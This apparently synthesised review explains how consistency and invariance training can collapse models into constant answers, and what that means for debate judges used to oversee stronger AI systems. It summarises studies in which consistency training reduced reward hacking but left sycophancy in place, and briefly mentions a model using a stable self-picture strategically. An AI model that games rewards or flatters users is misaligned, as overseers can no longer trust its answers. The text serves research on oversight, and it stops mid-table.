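# Trivial-solution collapse when models are trained for consistency and invariance, and what would prevent it in AI debate

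## Debate, judges and rewards for consistent answers

Consistency training methods reward a model for giving matching answers to related inputs, such as a reworded question or the same two arguments in the opposite order. They are appealing partly because nobody needs to know the right answer. Trivial-solution collapse is a failure of this training in which the model earns the reward with output that no longer depends on the input. This failure matters for AI debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, because many questions people would like to put to a debate have no agreed answer. The consistency of a verdict is then one of the few things about it that an experimenter can still measure.

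### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic game. Two AI models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them won. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. The judge may know far less than the debaters, but Irving and colleagues hoped the contest would make up for this. Their central claim is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, so a debater who says something false gives the opponent a way to win. Debate also spares the judge most of the work, because two strong opponents steer towards the point that decides their disagreement. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go can tell which of two masters won by counting the final score.

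Training uses the verdict as the reward. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe how two systems debate, a human judges, and reinforcement learning (training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely) strengthens the behaviour that won. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues had already expected a model that predicts human verdicts to judge most of the debates. In recent experiments the judge is often a language model, usually one weaker than the debaters, to imitate on a small scale the gap between people and future systems. Here "judge" means either the person or the model, and "transcript" means the debaters' speeches as the judge sees them.

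### Questions without an answer key

Most experiments on debate use questions with known answers. In the first one, by Irving and colleagues, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw nothing else. The classifier identified the digit 88.9% of the time from six pixels chosen this way, and 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. Computing either figure required knowing the correct digit. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses programming problems and logic puzzles because a program can check the answers, and it describes transfer to less checkable fields as a hypothesis. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues showed 369 people debates about detective stories, each with a known culprit.

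Suppose instead that the question is whether a city should ban private cars from its centre. Measurement could eventually settle the factual parts of the dispute, such as how far a ban would cut air pollution. But the verdict also depends on how much a shopkeeper's lost trade should count against a child's asthma, and there is no list of correct answers for that. The same is true of many moral questions and strategic ones, such as whether to sign a treaty that a rival may break. Irving and colleagues granted that one can doubt debate on complex moral questions and still believe that it works for telling cats from dogs. Buhl and colleagues limit their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy, to research questions that involve no value judgements. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), on reinforcement learning from AI feedback, leaves "fuzzy" tasks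 without automatic evaluation to future work, and identifies them as the tasks where better oversight would be most valuable.

A judge's consistency can be measured without an answer key. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a test for language-model judges. The judge compares two answers to a question, then compares them again in the opposite order, and the score counts the contradictions. Across thirteen models, the less consistent judges also tended to be less accurate on two labelled benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.89. Consistency was therefore a good guide to accuracy among judges that had not been optimised for this score. The correlations do not show whether it would remain a good guide if judges were trained to improve the score.

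### Four ways to change the input

In the car-ban debate, Debater 1 argues for the ban and Debater 2 argues against it. The judge reads the first speech labeled A and the second labeled B, then replies with the letter of the winner.

A paraphrase expresses the same meaning in different words. For example, "Should the city ban private cars from its centre?" becomes "Ought the city to close its centre to private cars?" A perturbation is a small, meaningless change, such as a typing error in a speech or a different page layout. If a system takes its input as a list of numbers, adding a little random noise also counts. An order swap shows the judge the same speeches in the opposite order, so the case against the ban now comes first and is labelled A. In a side swap, the debaters exchange the positions they argue for and write new speeches, so Debater 1 now attacks the ban and Debater 2 defends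 it.

A judge that attends only to the merits of the ban would respond to these changes as follows.

| Change to the input | Favoured position | Winning letter | Winning debater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | same | same | same |
| Perturbation | same | same | same |
| Order swap | same | changes | same |
| Side swap, with the case for the ban still first | same | same | changes |

The last row is the least secure because a side swap produces a new transcript, and if Debater 2 is the better advocate, the case for the ban may really have improved. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much the advocate can affect the decision. They had four language models write arguments for both sides of 15 appeal cases, and other models decide the cases. Although each advocate appeared on either side at random, the most persuasive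 beat the least persuasive between 63% and over 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

A smaller problem with order swaps is that they could put a reply before the argument it answers. This is a risk in the debates that Liu and colleagues used, where the speakers alternate and rebut each other. In the rounds that Elasky and colleagues run, both participants speak at once, so their speeches can be swapped without harm.

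The table's requirements are of two kinds, invariance and equivariance. Here f(x) is the judge's output on an input x, and T is a change to the input. Invariance means that the output stays the same, so f(T(x)) = f(x). Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, state this requirement for paraphrases. Equivariance means that the output changes in a specified way, T′, so f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)). For an order swap, T′ exchanges A and B. Feng and colleagues use 1 for "the first is better", −1 for "the second is better" and 0 for a tie, so a consistent judge's verdict after the swap is always the negative of its verdict before. Negation is similar. If the question becomes whether the city should refrain from banning cars, a "yes" should become a "no".

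The order swap falls under both terms, depending on what the experimenter records. The winning letter should be equivariant, changing when the order is swapped, while the favoured position, worked out from the letter and the order, should be invariant. Suppose a developer confuses the two and rewards the judge for giving the same letter before and after a swap. A judge that always answers A then gets the full reward, although it favours the ban in one order and opposes it in the other. If the developer instead rewards favouring the same position, that judge fails on every pair.

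### How often answers change

The flip rate is the share of pairs of related inputs on which the verdict changes when it should not. Training for consistency would hardly be worthwhile if the flip rate were tiny or the changes were harmless.

Faghih and colleagues measured the effect of wording on 13 language models. They took questions from four benchmarks, two on factual knowledge and two on mathematics, and had a model reword them. They kept a rewording only if its word overlap with the original was below 80% and two automatic checks confirmed that it asked the same thing. Human annotators who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed in 92% to 98% of cases. The models answered without random sampling, so any differences in their answers had to come from the wording.

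Average accuracy mostly changed by no more than five percentage points, but individual answers were much less stable. When Faghih and colleagues compared the answer to the original wording with the majority answer across the whole set of wordings, up to 23% of questions switched between correct and incorrect. Up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting predictions. One small model kept exactly the same accuracy on a factual benchmark while 23% of its answers switched, because it gained as many correct answers as it lost.

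These maxima come from small Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the strongest of the thirteen models on the factual questions, gave conflicting predictions on 8% to 30% of sets, depending on the benchmark. All thirteen date from 2025 or earlier, and larger models were generally more consistent, so current systems may do better. In some cases, a model failed on the original wording but succeeded on at least one other for 30% of the questions. Several attempts give more chances of a lucky guess than one, but a gap this large probably means the models had knowledge that some wordings failed to bring out.

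For judges, the closest measurement to the car-ban debate is again Suttle and Lillis's. They picked appeal cases in which at least one judge on the court had dissented, reasoning that competent experts disagree about such cases and no uncontroversial right answer exists. In a follow-up test, they reran the trials between two of their advocates with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. Across 20 judge set-ups, the winner changed in between 11% and 58% of trials.

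Only eight of the 20 judges significantly favoured one position, three the party shown first and five the party shown second. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning changed its verdict most often when the order was reversed, more often than if it had chosen at random each time. Checking its average lean would have missed this, because it chose the first party in 51% of trials. Some of the lowest rate of changed verdicts, 11%, is probably ordinary variation between runs, since the Gemini model with that rate departed from its usual answer in 8% to 11% of trials even when it saw no arguments.

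Human judges are not a reliable standard either. Feng and colleagues found that human annotators contradicted each other on 33% of difficult pairs after an order swap, compared with 25% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best model in their test. Different people saw the two orders, so the human figure includes ordinary disagreement between people. In the detective debates, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches using devices such as needless jargon or a logical fallacy. This moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side accused the true culprit. They had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one model judge, so the result shows that people can be swayed in this way but is weak evidence about a typical debate.

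This kind of inconsistency affects the training of debaters. If the verdict on the car ban depends on which speech comes first, a debater gains or loses reward because of its place in the transcript, and the learning algorithm treats that reward the same as reward for a good argument.

Judges also tend to be less accurate on the pairs where their verdicts flip. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compares the verdicts of four model judges with reference labels. Verdicts that survived the order swap matched the reference on 60% to 69% of pairs, so even these stable verdicts disagreed with it on 31% to 40%. Where the swap changed the verdict, the original had matched on only 47% to 51% of pairs, about what guessing would give. Hard comparisons may cause both the flips and the errors, so training that removes the flips would not necessarily remove the errors.

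Developers have already begun to reward judges for consistency. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites 2025 work that rewards a judge for giving the same verdict in both orders, as well as for being correct. For the car ban there is no reward for being correct, so only a consistency objective remains, which is a loss or reward that depends only on whether the outputs on related inputs match.

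A good result on such a measure can have more than one cause. Suttle and Lillis make this point about a related measure, how much a change of advocate sways a judge. A judge may seem unmoved because it relies on its own analysis, or because it cannot evaluate competing arguments and decides by chance or by some irrelevant habit. The formula of Feng and colleagues has a similar gap. A judge that calls every pair a tie never contradicts itself, because a tie counts as zero and zero is its own negative. Anyone who plans to train a model on the stability of its verdicts first needs to know what besides good judgment would earn a perfect score.

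## What collapse is, and why a consistency objective permits it

A judge that ignores the debate can earn a perfect consistency score, and a short calculation shows why. Let the output f(x) be a number, such as the probability of "yes". Group the inputs into classes of equivalents, so that one class holds all the wordings of one question. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, define the objective as the expected distance between a model's outputs on two perturbed versions of the same input. For image models, Jha, Blaschko and colleagues (2024), in *The common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches*, use the expected distance between the outputs on a picture and on an altered copy of it. With squared distance, and two wordings x and x′ that the developer draws independently from the same class, the loss is

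L = E[(f(x) − f(x′))²],

where E is the average over all classes and draws.

Within one class, let m be the mean output and v the variance, which is the average squared distance from m. The difference f(x) − f(x′) equals (f(x) − m) − (f(x′) − m). Squaring it gives two squared terms, each with average v, and a cross term that averages zero because the draws are independent. The class therefore contributes 2v, and

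L = 2 × (average variance within classes).

The variance of the output over all inputs is the sum of this within-class variance and a between-class variance, which measures how widely the class means are spread. The loss contains only the within-class part, so it reaches zero whenever each question gets the same answer in all its wordings, regardless of how the answers to different questions compare. A constant output meets this condition, and so does any rule that depends only on a feature shared by all wordings of a question, such as its topic.

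### Four models with perfect consistency

Take four questions with uncontroversial answers, each in two wordings.

| Question | Paraphrase | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do petrol cars emit carbon dioxide? | Does a petrol car give off carbon dioxide? | yes |
| Do bicycles run on petrol? | Does a bicycle need petrol to move? | no |
| Does asthma affect the airways? | Is asthma a disease of the airways? | yes |
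| Is asthma contagious? | Can one person catch asthma from another? | no |

Four models answer the questions. The first is always correct, the second always answers "yes", and the third always gives "yes" a probability of 50%. The fourth answers "yes" to questions about transport and "no" to questions about medicine. Each model gives the same output for both wordings of a question.

| Model | Probability of "yes", question by question | Variance within questions | Variance between questions | Correct answers |
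|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 4 of 4 |
| Always yes | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| Always 50% | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 4 on average |
| Topic rule | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 2 of 4 |

All four have a loss of zero. The topic rule's answers also vary between questions as much as the correct model's do, so checking that answers vary would catch the two constant models but not the topic rule.

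The 50% model gets a perfect score because the loss compares probabilities. If training instead compares sampled answers, two answers from a model that says "yes" with probability p match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is one half when p is 50%. This reward favours certainty, but the model can still hedge in words, because two answers of "it depends" always match.

### Complete collapse, partial collapse and locked-in errors

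The always-yes and always-50% models have collapsed completely, because they give the same output for every input. *Collapse-Proof Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Sansone, Lebailly and Tuytelaars, 2025) uses the term "representation collapse" for the equivalent in image models, where the network turns every picture into the same list of numbers.

The topic rule is an example of partial collapse, in which the output still depends on the input, but only on a few of its features. Sansone and colleagues describe two related failures. In dimensional collapse, the lists of numbers vary in fewer directions than they could. In cluster collapse, the network sorts all the pictures into only some of the available groups. A similarly collapsed debate judge might give one verdict on every transport policy and another on every medical one, whatever the debaters argued.

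A model can also learn to ignore just one part of its input. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained models to give the same answer with and without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". Hints that named the correct answer lost about as much influence as misleading ones.

A model can also fall back on a default answer or a hedge, such as "there are good arguments on both sides". A model that does this on every question has collapsed completely, but some models may do it only on hard questions. For example, a judge could decide factual disputes on their merits and declare every moral debate a tie. A test on questions with known answers would not reveal the problem.

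Giving the same wrong answer to both wordings of a question is a different failure from collapse. Suppose a model answers the first three questions correctly but says, in both wordings, that asthma is contagious. Its loss is zero, but it has not collapsed, because its output still depends on the input. A remedy for collapse that forces the model to distinguish between questions may therefore not correct this kind of error.

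Africa and Mani found evidence of this kind of entrenchment. They trained open models to have one of several faults, then applied seven consistency methods. Reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task, decreased in 63% of 175 runs. Sycophancy, here the habit of confirming a user's wrong arithmetic, decreased in only 25% of 174 runs. Their explanation is that sycophantic answers persist under consistency training because they follow a stable template, while reward hacking is less likely to persist because it takes many forms.

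A control experiment supports only half of this explanation. When Africa and Mani fine-tuned the models on their own answers without selecting for agreement or quality, reward hacking still fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points, but sycophancy barely changed. The consistency requirement may therefore have had little to do with the drop in reward hacking, while selecting or refining the answers seems to have increased sycophancy. The increase also depended on the starting model. Among the Llama models they compared, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions and hardly changed in those already trained to follow instructions.

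### What else the training rewards

The argument that consistency training leads to collapse has three premises: a constant output minimises the objective, nothing else in the training rules out a constant output, and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters) ends up at a solution that produces one.

The variance formula shows that a model minimises an invariance objective if it gives the same output for every input. Equivariance rules out some of these constant outputs by requiring the output to change in a specified way when the input changes. For example, if negating a question must change the probability of "yes" from p to 1 − p, a model that always answers yes fails, but a model that always answers 50% passes because 1 − 0.5 is still 0.5.

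Other parts of the training may rule out constant answers. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained only for agreement between paraphrases learned to answer "Yes" to everything, and that adding a loss for wrong answers prevented this. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) credits a penalty for drifting from the original model with preventing trivial answers.

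*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the most general case for training on consistency. Standard training uses a pointwise loss, which scores each answer on its own. Pres and colleagues argue that such a loss cannot detect some faults. A model might support the car ban when the user favours it and oppose it when the user does not. Each answer could look reasonable by itself, so the fault shows only when the answers are compared.

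They express each requirement as a rule that if the inputs are related in a certain way, the outputs must be related in a corresponding way. A set of answers scores 0 if it obeys the rule and −1 if it breaks it. Inputs that are not related in that way score 0 whatever the model answers, so the rule doesn't constrain those answers, just as the variance formula doesn't constrain answers across classes. Some of their rules are stricter. One requires a model to give contradictory verdicts on contradictory statements, which a model that always gives the same answer cannot do, but a model with a coherent set of false beliefs can.

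Pres and colleagues do not propose training on consistency alone. They write that a pointwise loss should accompany it "to prevent trivial solutions", and they give three ways to combine the two:

- With a hard constraint, only models that satisfy the consistency rule are eligible, and training looks for the one with the best pointwise score.
- With a soft constraint, training maximises the pointwise score plus λ times the consistency score, where λ sets the balance.
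- With posterior regularisation, training finds the consistent distribution of answers closest to the model's present one and moves the model towards it, while still optimising the pointwise score.

As they note, developers usually approximate posterior regularisation by sampling answers, discarding the inconsistent ones and fine-tuning the model on the rest. Suppose a model supports the car ban with probability 90% under one wording and 60% under another. If we sample one answer independently under each wording, both are "yes" 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.6) and both are "no" 4% of the time (0.1 × 0.4). Of the pairs that survive the filter, 93% are "yes", compared with the model's average support of 75%, so one round of filtering has strengthened the opinion the model started with. The filter doesn't push the model towards "yes" on any other question.

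On the car ban, the pointwise part cannot reward accuracy, but Pres and colleagues also allow it to reward closeness to the original model, used as a reference, which can be measured for any question. This penalises giving the same answer to every question, because the original model answers different questions differently. However, it guards against collapse by favouring the original model's answers, good or bad.

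Later in the paper they answer the objection that their approach only moves the difficulty into choosing the right rules. They reply that recognising a conflict between two answers is much easier than writing consistent answers from scratch. They concede that a model could avoid contradiction by becoming overly cautious, and suggest also training it to be helpful and specific, or limiting how far it drifts from its original behaviour. A reward for specificity would discourage the hedge on the car ban, since a reader can recognise an evasive verdict without knowing the right one. It would not discourage a topic rule or a confident error.

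Pres and colleagues leave open whether consistency training would make models too rigid where context should matter. They also acknowledge the risks that plausible explanations can persuade human graders and that strong demands for consistency could encourage a model to form a stable picture of itself and use it strategically. They do not consider these concerns decisive, because they expect a model that reliably describes its own behaviour to be easier to oversee.

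### Whether training reaches a constant

A pretrained language model already gives different answers to different questions. It can become consistent by settling on one answer to each, but it would have to reverse many of its answers to become constant. Suppose a model starts at 80% "yes" on two of the four questions above and 20% on the other two. The objective permits collapse but doesn't require it, because the model earns the full reward either by moving to 100% on the first two and 0% on the others, or by moving to 100% on all four. Moving to 100% on all four requires a larger change.

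*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses the simplest case, in which the related inputs are identical copies of one question. The model answers several times, and each answer that matches the majority earns a reward. He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 100%, whether or not it is correct. With a penalty of strength β for moving away from the previous round's model, a full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 60% rises to about 80%, 92% and 97% over three full updates, although real updates are smaller. If the penalty were always for moving away from the initial model, the odds would rise by this factor only once, and the answer would settle at about 80%.

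In another experiment, He and colleagues trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a closely related reward for confidence. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's first preference, right or wrong, which is locking in. The experiment could hardly have shown anything else, because when a model trains on a single problem, the answers to other problems can't influence its answer.

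Training on many problems at once introduces such a pull. Jha and colleagues explain it for image models that output vectors of length one. Each training step moves a picture's vector towards the average vector of its altered copies. That average is the sum of a centre shared by all pictures and a remainder specific to the picture. All the vectors therefore move towards the same centre, and because their length is fixed, the part specific to each picture shrinks as the shared part grows.

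Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, develops a similar account for majority-vote training on yes/no problems. Let z be the log-odds of "yes" on one problem, which is zero at a probability of 50%. On average, z changes at the rate

(η/N) × F(z) + ηλ² × (average of F over all problems),

where η is the size of a training step, N is the number of problems and λ is the strength of a parameter that moves every answer in the same direction, such as a general bias towards "yes". With three sampled answers per problem, F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of "yes". F is positive above 50% and negative below it, so the first term pushes each problem towards its own majority answer. It shrinks as N grows, because each problem receives a smaller share of the training. The second term does not shrink, because the shared parameter collects the signal from all of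 them.

If half the problems lean each way, the shared pushes cancel at first. Random sampling then tips the balance slightly, say towards "yes". While the probabilities lie between about 21% and 79%, this small shift strengthens the pull on problems that lean towards "yes" and weakens it on the others, so the shift grows. Outside that range it shrinks. The outcome is a race between settling each problem separately and drifting towards one answer for all, and Ding derives the number of problems at which the drift begins to win:

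N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)]).

Here δ is the size of the initial random shift, a is the starting confidence in log-odds and F* is the largest value of F. Collapse takes fewer problems when the shared parameter is strong or the model starts out unsure. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and a starting confidence of 62%, the threshold was about 536 problems. Accuracy stayed near its initial level below that threshold, but above it the model converged on the same answer for every problem, and accuracy fell to chance while the reward rose towards its maximum. Models that started outside the unstable range never collapsed.

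Ding then tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, which had to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. The ordinary network collapsed more often when it trained on more problems or started with less confidence. A second version was built to be equivariant, meaning that swapping the two halves of the input always reversed its answer, much as an order swap should reverse the letter a judge picks as the winner. No parameter change could push all its answers the same way, and it never collapsed, but collapse returned when Ding added a shared bias back.

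The theory is less reliable as a forecast. Its best predictor, calculated from the network before training, was right in 71% of cases about whether collapse was more likely than not, and most of its errors were missed collapses. One confident network, which should have been safe according to the theory, collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The experiment still shows that the optimiser can turn a network that uses its input into one that gives the same output for every input. If language models are less certain about policy and moral questions than about arithmetic, training on a large set of contested questions would come close to the conditions in which Ding's model predicts collapse.

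Ding also tried a bonus for keeping the answers balanced between "yes" and "no" across each batch of problems. In the Transformer, this prevented the constant answer, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network became confident and gave both answers about equally often, in a pattern unrelated to the sums.

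## When language models trained for agreement stop using the input

Ding's network was tiny and only compared sums. Pretrained language models have far more knowledge to lose, yet several of them have also ended up giving one answer to everything. Developers had rewarded these models either for agreement between their answers to two wordings of a question or for agreement among several answers to the same prompt. None of the experiments trained a debate judge, and all of them used questions with known answers, so the researchers could see accuracy fall while the model became more consistent.

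### A medical model that always said yes

MedGemma-4B is a Google model of about four billion parameters that answers questions about medical images. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* tests it on 158 yes/no questions about chest X-rays. The correct answer is "yes" for half of them. The model answered 84.2% of the questions correctly, but a paraphrase changed its answer on 14.6%. In one example from a separate set, the log-odds of "yes" were 8.75, near certainty, when the model was asked "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lungs). They fell to −0.625, a slight "no", when it was asked "Is pleural fluid present?" about the same image.

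The researchers first tried to remove such flips with a consistency objective alone. Let p be the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the original question and p′ its probabilities for the paraphrase. The loss is

L_cons = ½ [KL(p‖p′) + KL(p′‖p)],

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical.

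After one epoch (a single pass through the training data), the model answered "Yes" to every question, whatever the X-ray showed. Accuracy fell to about 50%, the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes". If this run used the same 500 pairs and batches of eight as the final version, the collapse took only about 63 updates.

They argue that an arbitrary answer satisfies the loss as well as a correct one, and is easier because it doesn't require interpreting the image. But MedGemma could already interpret the images well enough to score 84%, so learning to give its existing answer to each question consistently would have been a smaller change than switching to arbitrary answers.

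The form of the loss suggests a further reason. With only two possible answers, it simplifies to

L_cons = ½ × (difference in the probability of "yes") × (difference in its log-odds).

For the two questions about lung fluid, this comes to 3.05. Adding 5 to both log-odds leaves them 9.375 apart but brings both probabilities close to 100%, so the loss drops to 0.06. A general bias towards "Yes" thus removes nearly all the loss on this pair without reconciling the two wordings. This bias resembles the shared parameter in Ding's account because it acts on every question. It cannot fully explain the collapse, since the collapsed model's log-odds also moved close together.

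To prevent the collapse, the researchers added a loss for wrong answers:

L = L_cons + λ [−log p(y) − log p′(y)],

where y is the correct answer and λ, the weight of the new term, is 1. The flip rate fell to 4.4%, or 7 questions instead of 23. Accuracy was 82.3%, three fewer correct answers than before training, which is well within chance variation. The model now said "yes" 76 times and "no" 82 times. On 250 questions from a second collection of X-rays, which played no part in the training, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

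The collapsed model would still have ranked first if judged by flip rate alone. In preliminary runs, a smaller λ risked partial collapse, while a larger one improved consistency less. The paper reports no run with only the accuracy term, so some of the improvement may come from training on 500 questions with known answers. The remedy is also limited because it needs such answers, and none exist for the car ban.

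### Rewarding the majority answer

A model's own answers can also serve as its training labels. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with a majority-vote reward of the kind He and colleagues analysed. At each step, the model answers 16 problems 32 times each. A response gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is the most common one for that problem, and 0 otherwise. The average reward on a problem is therefore the majority share, the fraction of responses that give the most common answer. All 32 responses come from the same prompt, so the reward never compares answers across paraphrases.

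The method works for a while because the majority answer is right more often than a single response. Shafayat and colleagues trained on three sets of problems and tested on other competition problems. At its best, the model trained on majority answers was roughly twice as accurate as the original model. With two of the training sets, MATH and past exams from the American competition AIME, it was about as accurate as a model trained on the true answers.

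The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 mostly competition-level problems. The majority-vote model's test accuracy initially rose about as fast as that of the model trained on true answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the model trained on true answers kept improving. Each step used 16 problems, so the decline began before the majority-vote model had trained on every problem once.

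As accuracy fell, the reward jumped, as did the model's divergence from the base model it started from. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every prompt with a few incoherent tokens and the final answer 1. For example, when asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, the model began counting them before training, but afterwards it wrote "espionage" and answered 1 instead of the correct 8.

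The reward depended only on whether the model's answers to the same problem agreed, so giving one answer to every problem guaranteed agreement. Shafayat and colleagues expect training to lead to this behavior when it is easier to learn than solving the problems. Their training included a penalty for drifting from the base model, but at a weight of 0.001 it did not stop the collapse. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

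### Correct reasoning followed by the wrong answer

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a collapse that is harder to spot than one that produces obvious nonsense. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model, on physics, chemistry and biology problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority. They took the majority answer from sixteen responses to each prompt and used the first eight to update the model. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

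Rahman and colleagues print excerpts from two responses at step 846. One problem asks how to prepare a sugar solution, and the model correctly calculates that this takes 68.4 grams of sucrose. The other asks for the maximum speed of a wheel under a driving torque and friction, and the model derives the right formula. Both responses then give 0 as the final answer. Both earned the full reward because all the other responses to the same problem also ended in 0. Two examples are too few to establish how uniform the behaviour was, but Rahman and colleagues describe the model as converging on a single output whatever the problem.

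This reward scored only the final answer, so the reasoning could stay correct while the answer stopped depending on it. A debate judge might fail in the same way, carefully assessing both speeches and then giving the same verdict every time. Someone who checked only the quality of the assessments would miss the failure.

Rahman and colleagues made the task easier than it would be without labels by using the true answers to select problems that the model solved at least once, but not every time, in 16 attempts. Even so, the only model that improved and stayed stable under the majority-vote reward was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose pretraining included about a trillion extra tokens of mathematical text. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained on mathematics, got worse while its reward rose. Rewarding a model's confidence instead of the majority share led to collapse in every setting, including with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

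Rahman and colleagues prevented this collapse in Llama by fine-tuning the base version on 43,500 problems with worked reasoning before the reinforcement learning. Majority-vote training then improved its accuracy on held-out problems. The gains were larger when the model had first trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the same problems with final solutions but no reasoning did not produce these gains. The worked examples came from a collection the researchers had filtered for correct answers, so this protection against collapse also relied on outside knowledge of which answers were right.

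### Stable runs and warning signs

Shafayat and colleagues also found that the majority-vote reward did not ruin the model when they trained it on just 30 problems. For nearly every problem, the model's responses converged on one answer, but accuracy stayed high. The researchers suspect that the small number of problems explains this. Once all the responses to a problem agree, they earn the same reward and the model has nothing left to learn from them. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the responses still disagree. This fits Ding's finding that collapse becomes more likely as the number of problems grows.

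The difficulty of the problems also affected whether the model collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues selected the easiest third of DAPO, either by how often the base model was right or by the size of its majority, the second of which needs no labels. The model did not collapse during three passes through either selection. Three passes take about as many steps as one pass through the full set, so these runs continued well beyond the point where training on the full set had failed. Training also stayed stable when the majority labels came from the unchanged base model, a form of frozen target.

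Some of the other stable runs are weaker evidence. The model completed ten passes through the AIME problems without collapsing, but at 16 problems a step that is only about 570 steps, and the DAPO run had barely begun to decline at that point. On MATH, accuracy collapsed when training went beyond two passes.

The full DAPO run and the run on its easiest third give a direct comparison of the warning signs.

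| Measure | All of DAPO | Easiest third |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, or majority share | jumps suddenly | rises early, then stays near 0.9 |
| Divergence from the base model | jumps at the same time | stays much lower |
| Randomness of the text (entropy) | becomes very high | does not surge |
| Accuracy on other problems | falls sharply | does not fall |

A high majority share is not enough to diagnose collapse, because the healthy run had one too. A sudden jump in that share late in training, together with a jump in divergence, is stronger evidence. Varied text does not rule out collapse either. The collapsed model produced almost random words around an answer that never changed, so a developer who monitored only the diversity of its text would have thought it was exploring.

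Only the last row of the table needs correct answers. Shafayat and colleagues suggest setting aside a small labelled set and stopping training when accuracy on it peaks. One per cent of DAPO, about 174 problems, was enough to find a good stopping point, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the tests. A developer training a judge of contested questions could track its accuracy on factual questions instead, but would have to assume that its verdicts on the car ban start to get worse at the same time.

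The developer could also count how often each final answer appears across different questions, which needs no labels. This would have exposed the model that always said "Yes" and the one that always answered 1, but not Ding's network with the balance bonus, which gave both answers equally often.

### When wrong majorities cancel out

Training a model on its own majority vote can come close to training on true answers, even though the vote only returns the answer the model already prefers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, look for the explanation in the whole batch of problems rather than in each problem separately. Each update adds up the contributions of many problems and applies the total to the same parameters. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem.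 A wrong majority therefore has little effect on its own problem, but errors on many problems matter if they push the model in the same direction.

Let G_vote be the total update from majority votes and G_true the one from true answers. Wilson and colleagues write

G_vote = (1 − b) G_true + E,

where b measures how much of the true update is missing and E is the part at right angles to it. A positive b only makes the step shorter, whereas E changes its direction. If R is the length of E divided by the length of G_true, then

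R² = ε (s_e²/s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g].

Here B is the number of problems in the batch, and ε is the share of them with a wrong majority. On one problem, s_e is the typical length of the error and s_g is the typical length of the true contribution. The alignment ρ_e measures how much the errors on different problems point the same way, and ρ_g measures the same for the true contributions. Each is zero when the directions are unrelated.

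Using more problems averages out unrelated errors but does little to reduce the effect of shared ones. Suppose 30% of majorities are wrong, errors and true contributions have the same typical length, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to a value that Wilson and colleagues measured. If the errors are unrelated, R falls from 22% with 256 problems to 4% with 10,000. If the errors are as aligned as the true contributions, R falls only from 35% to 30%.

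Wilson and colleagues then compared rewards on the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Their measure of agreement is 1 when a reward's expected update points in the same direction as the true update, 0 when the directions are unrelated, and negative when it points away from the true update. The measure is a corrected estimate, so it can be slightly above 1.

| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Agreement with the true direction |
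|---|---|---|
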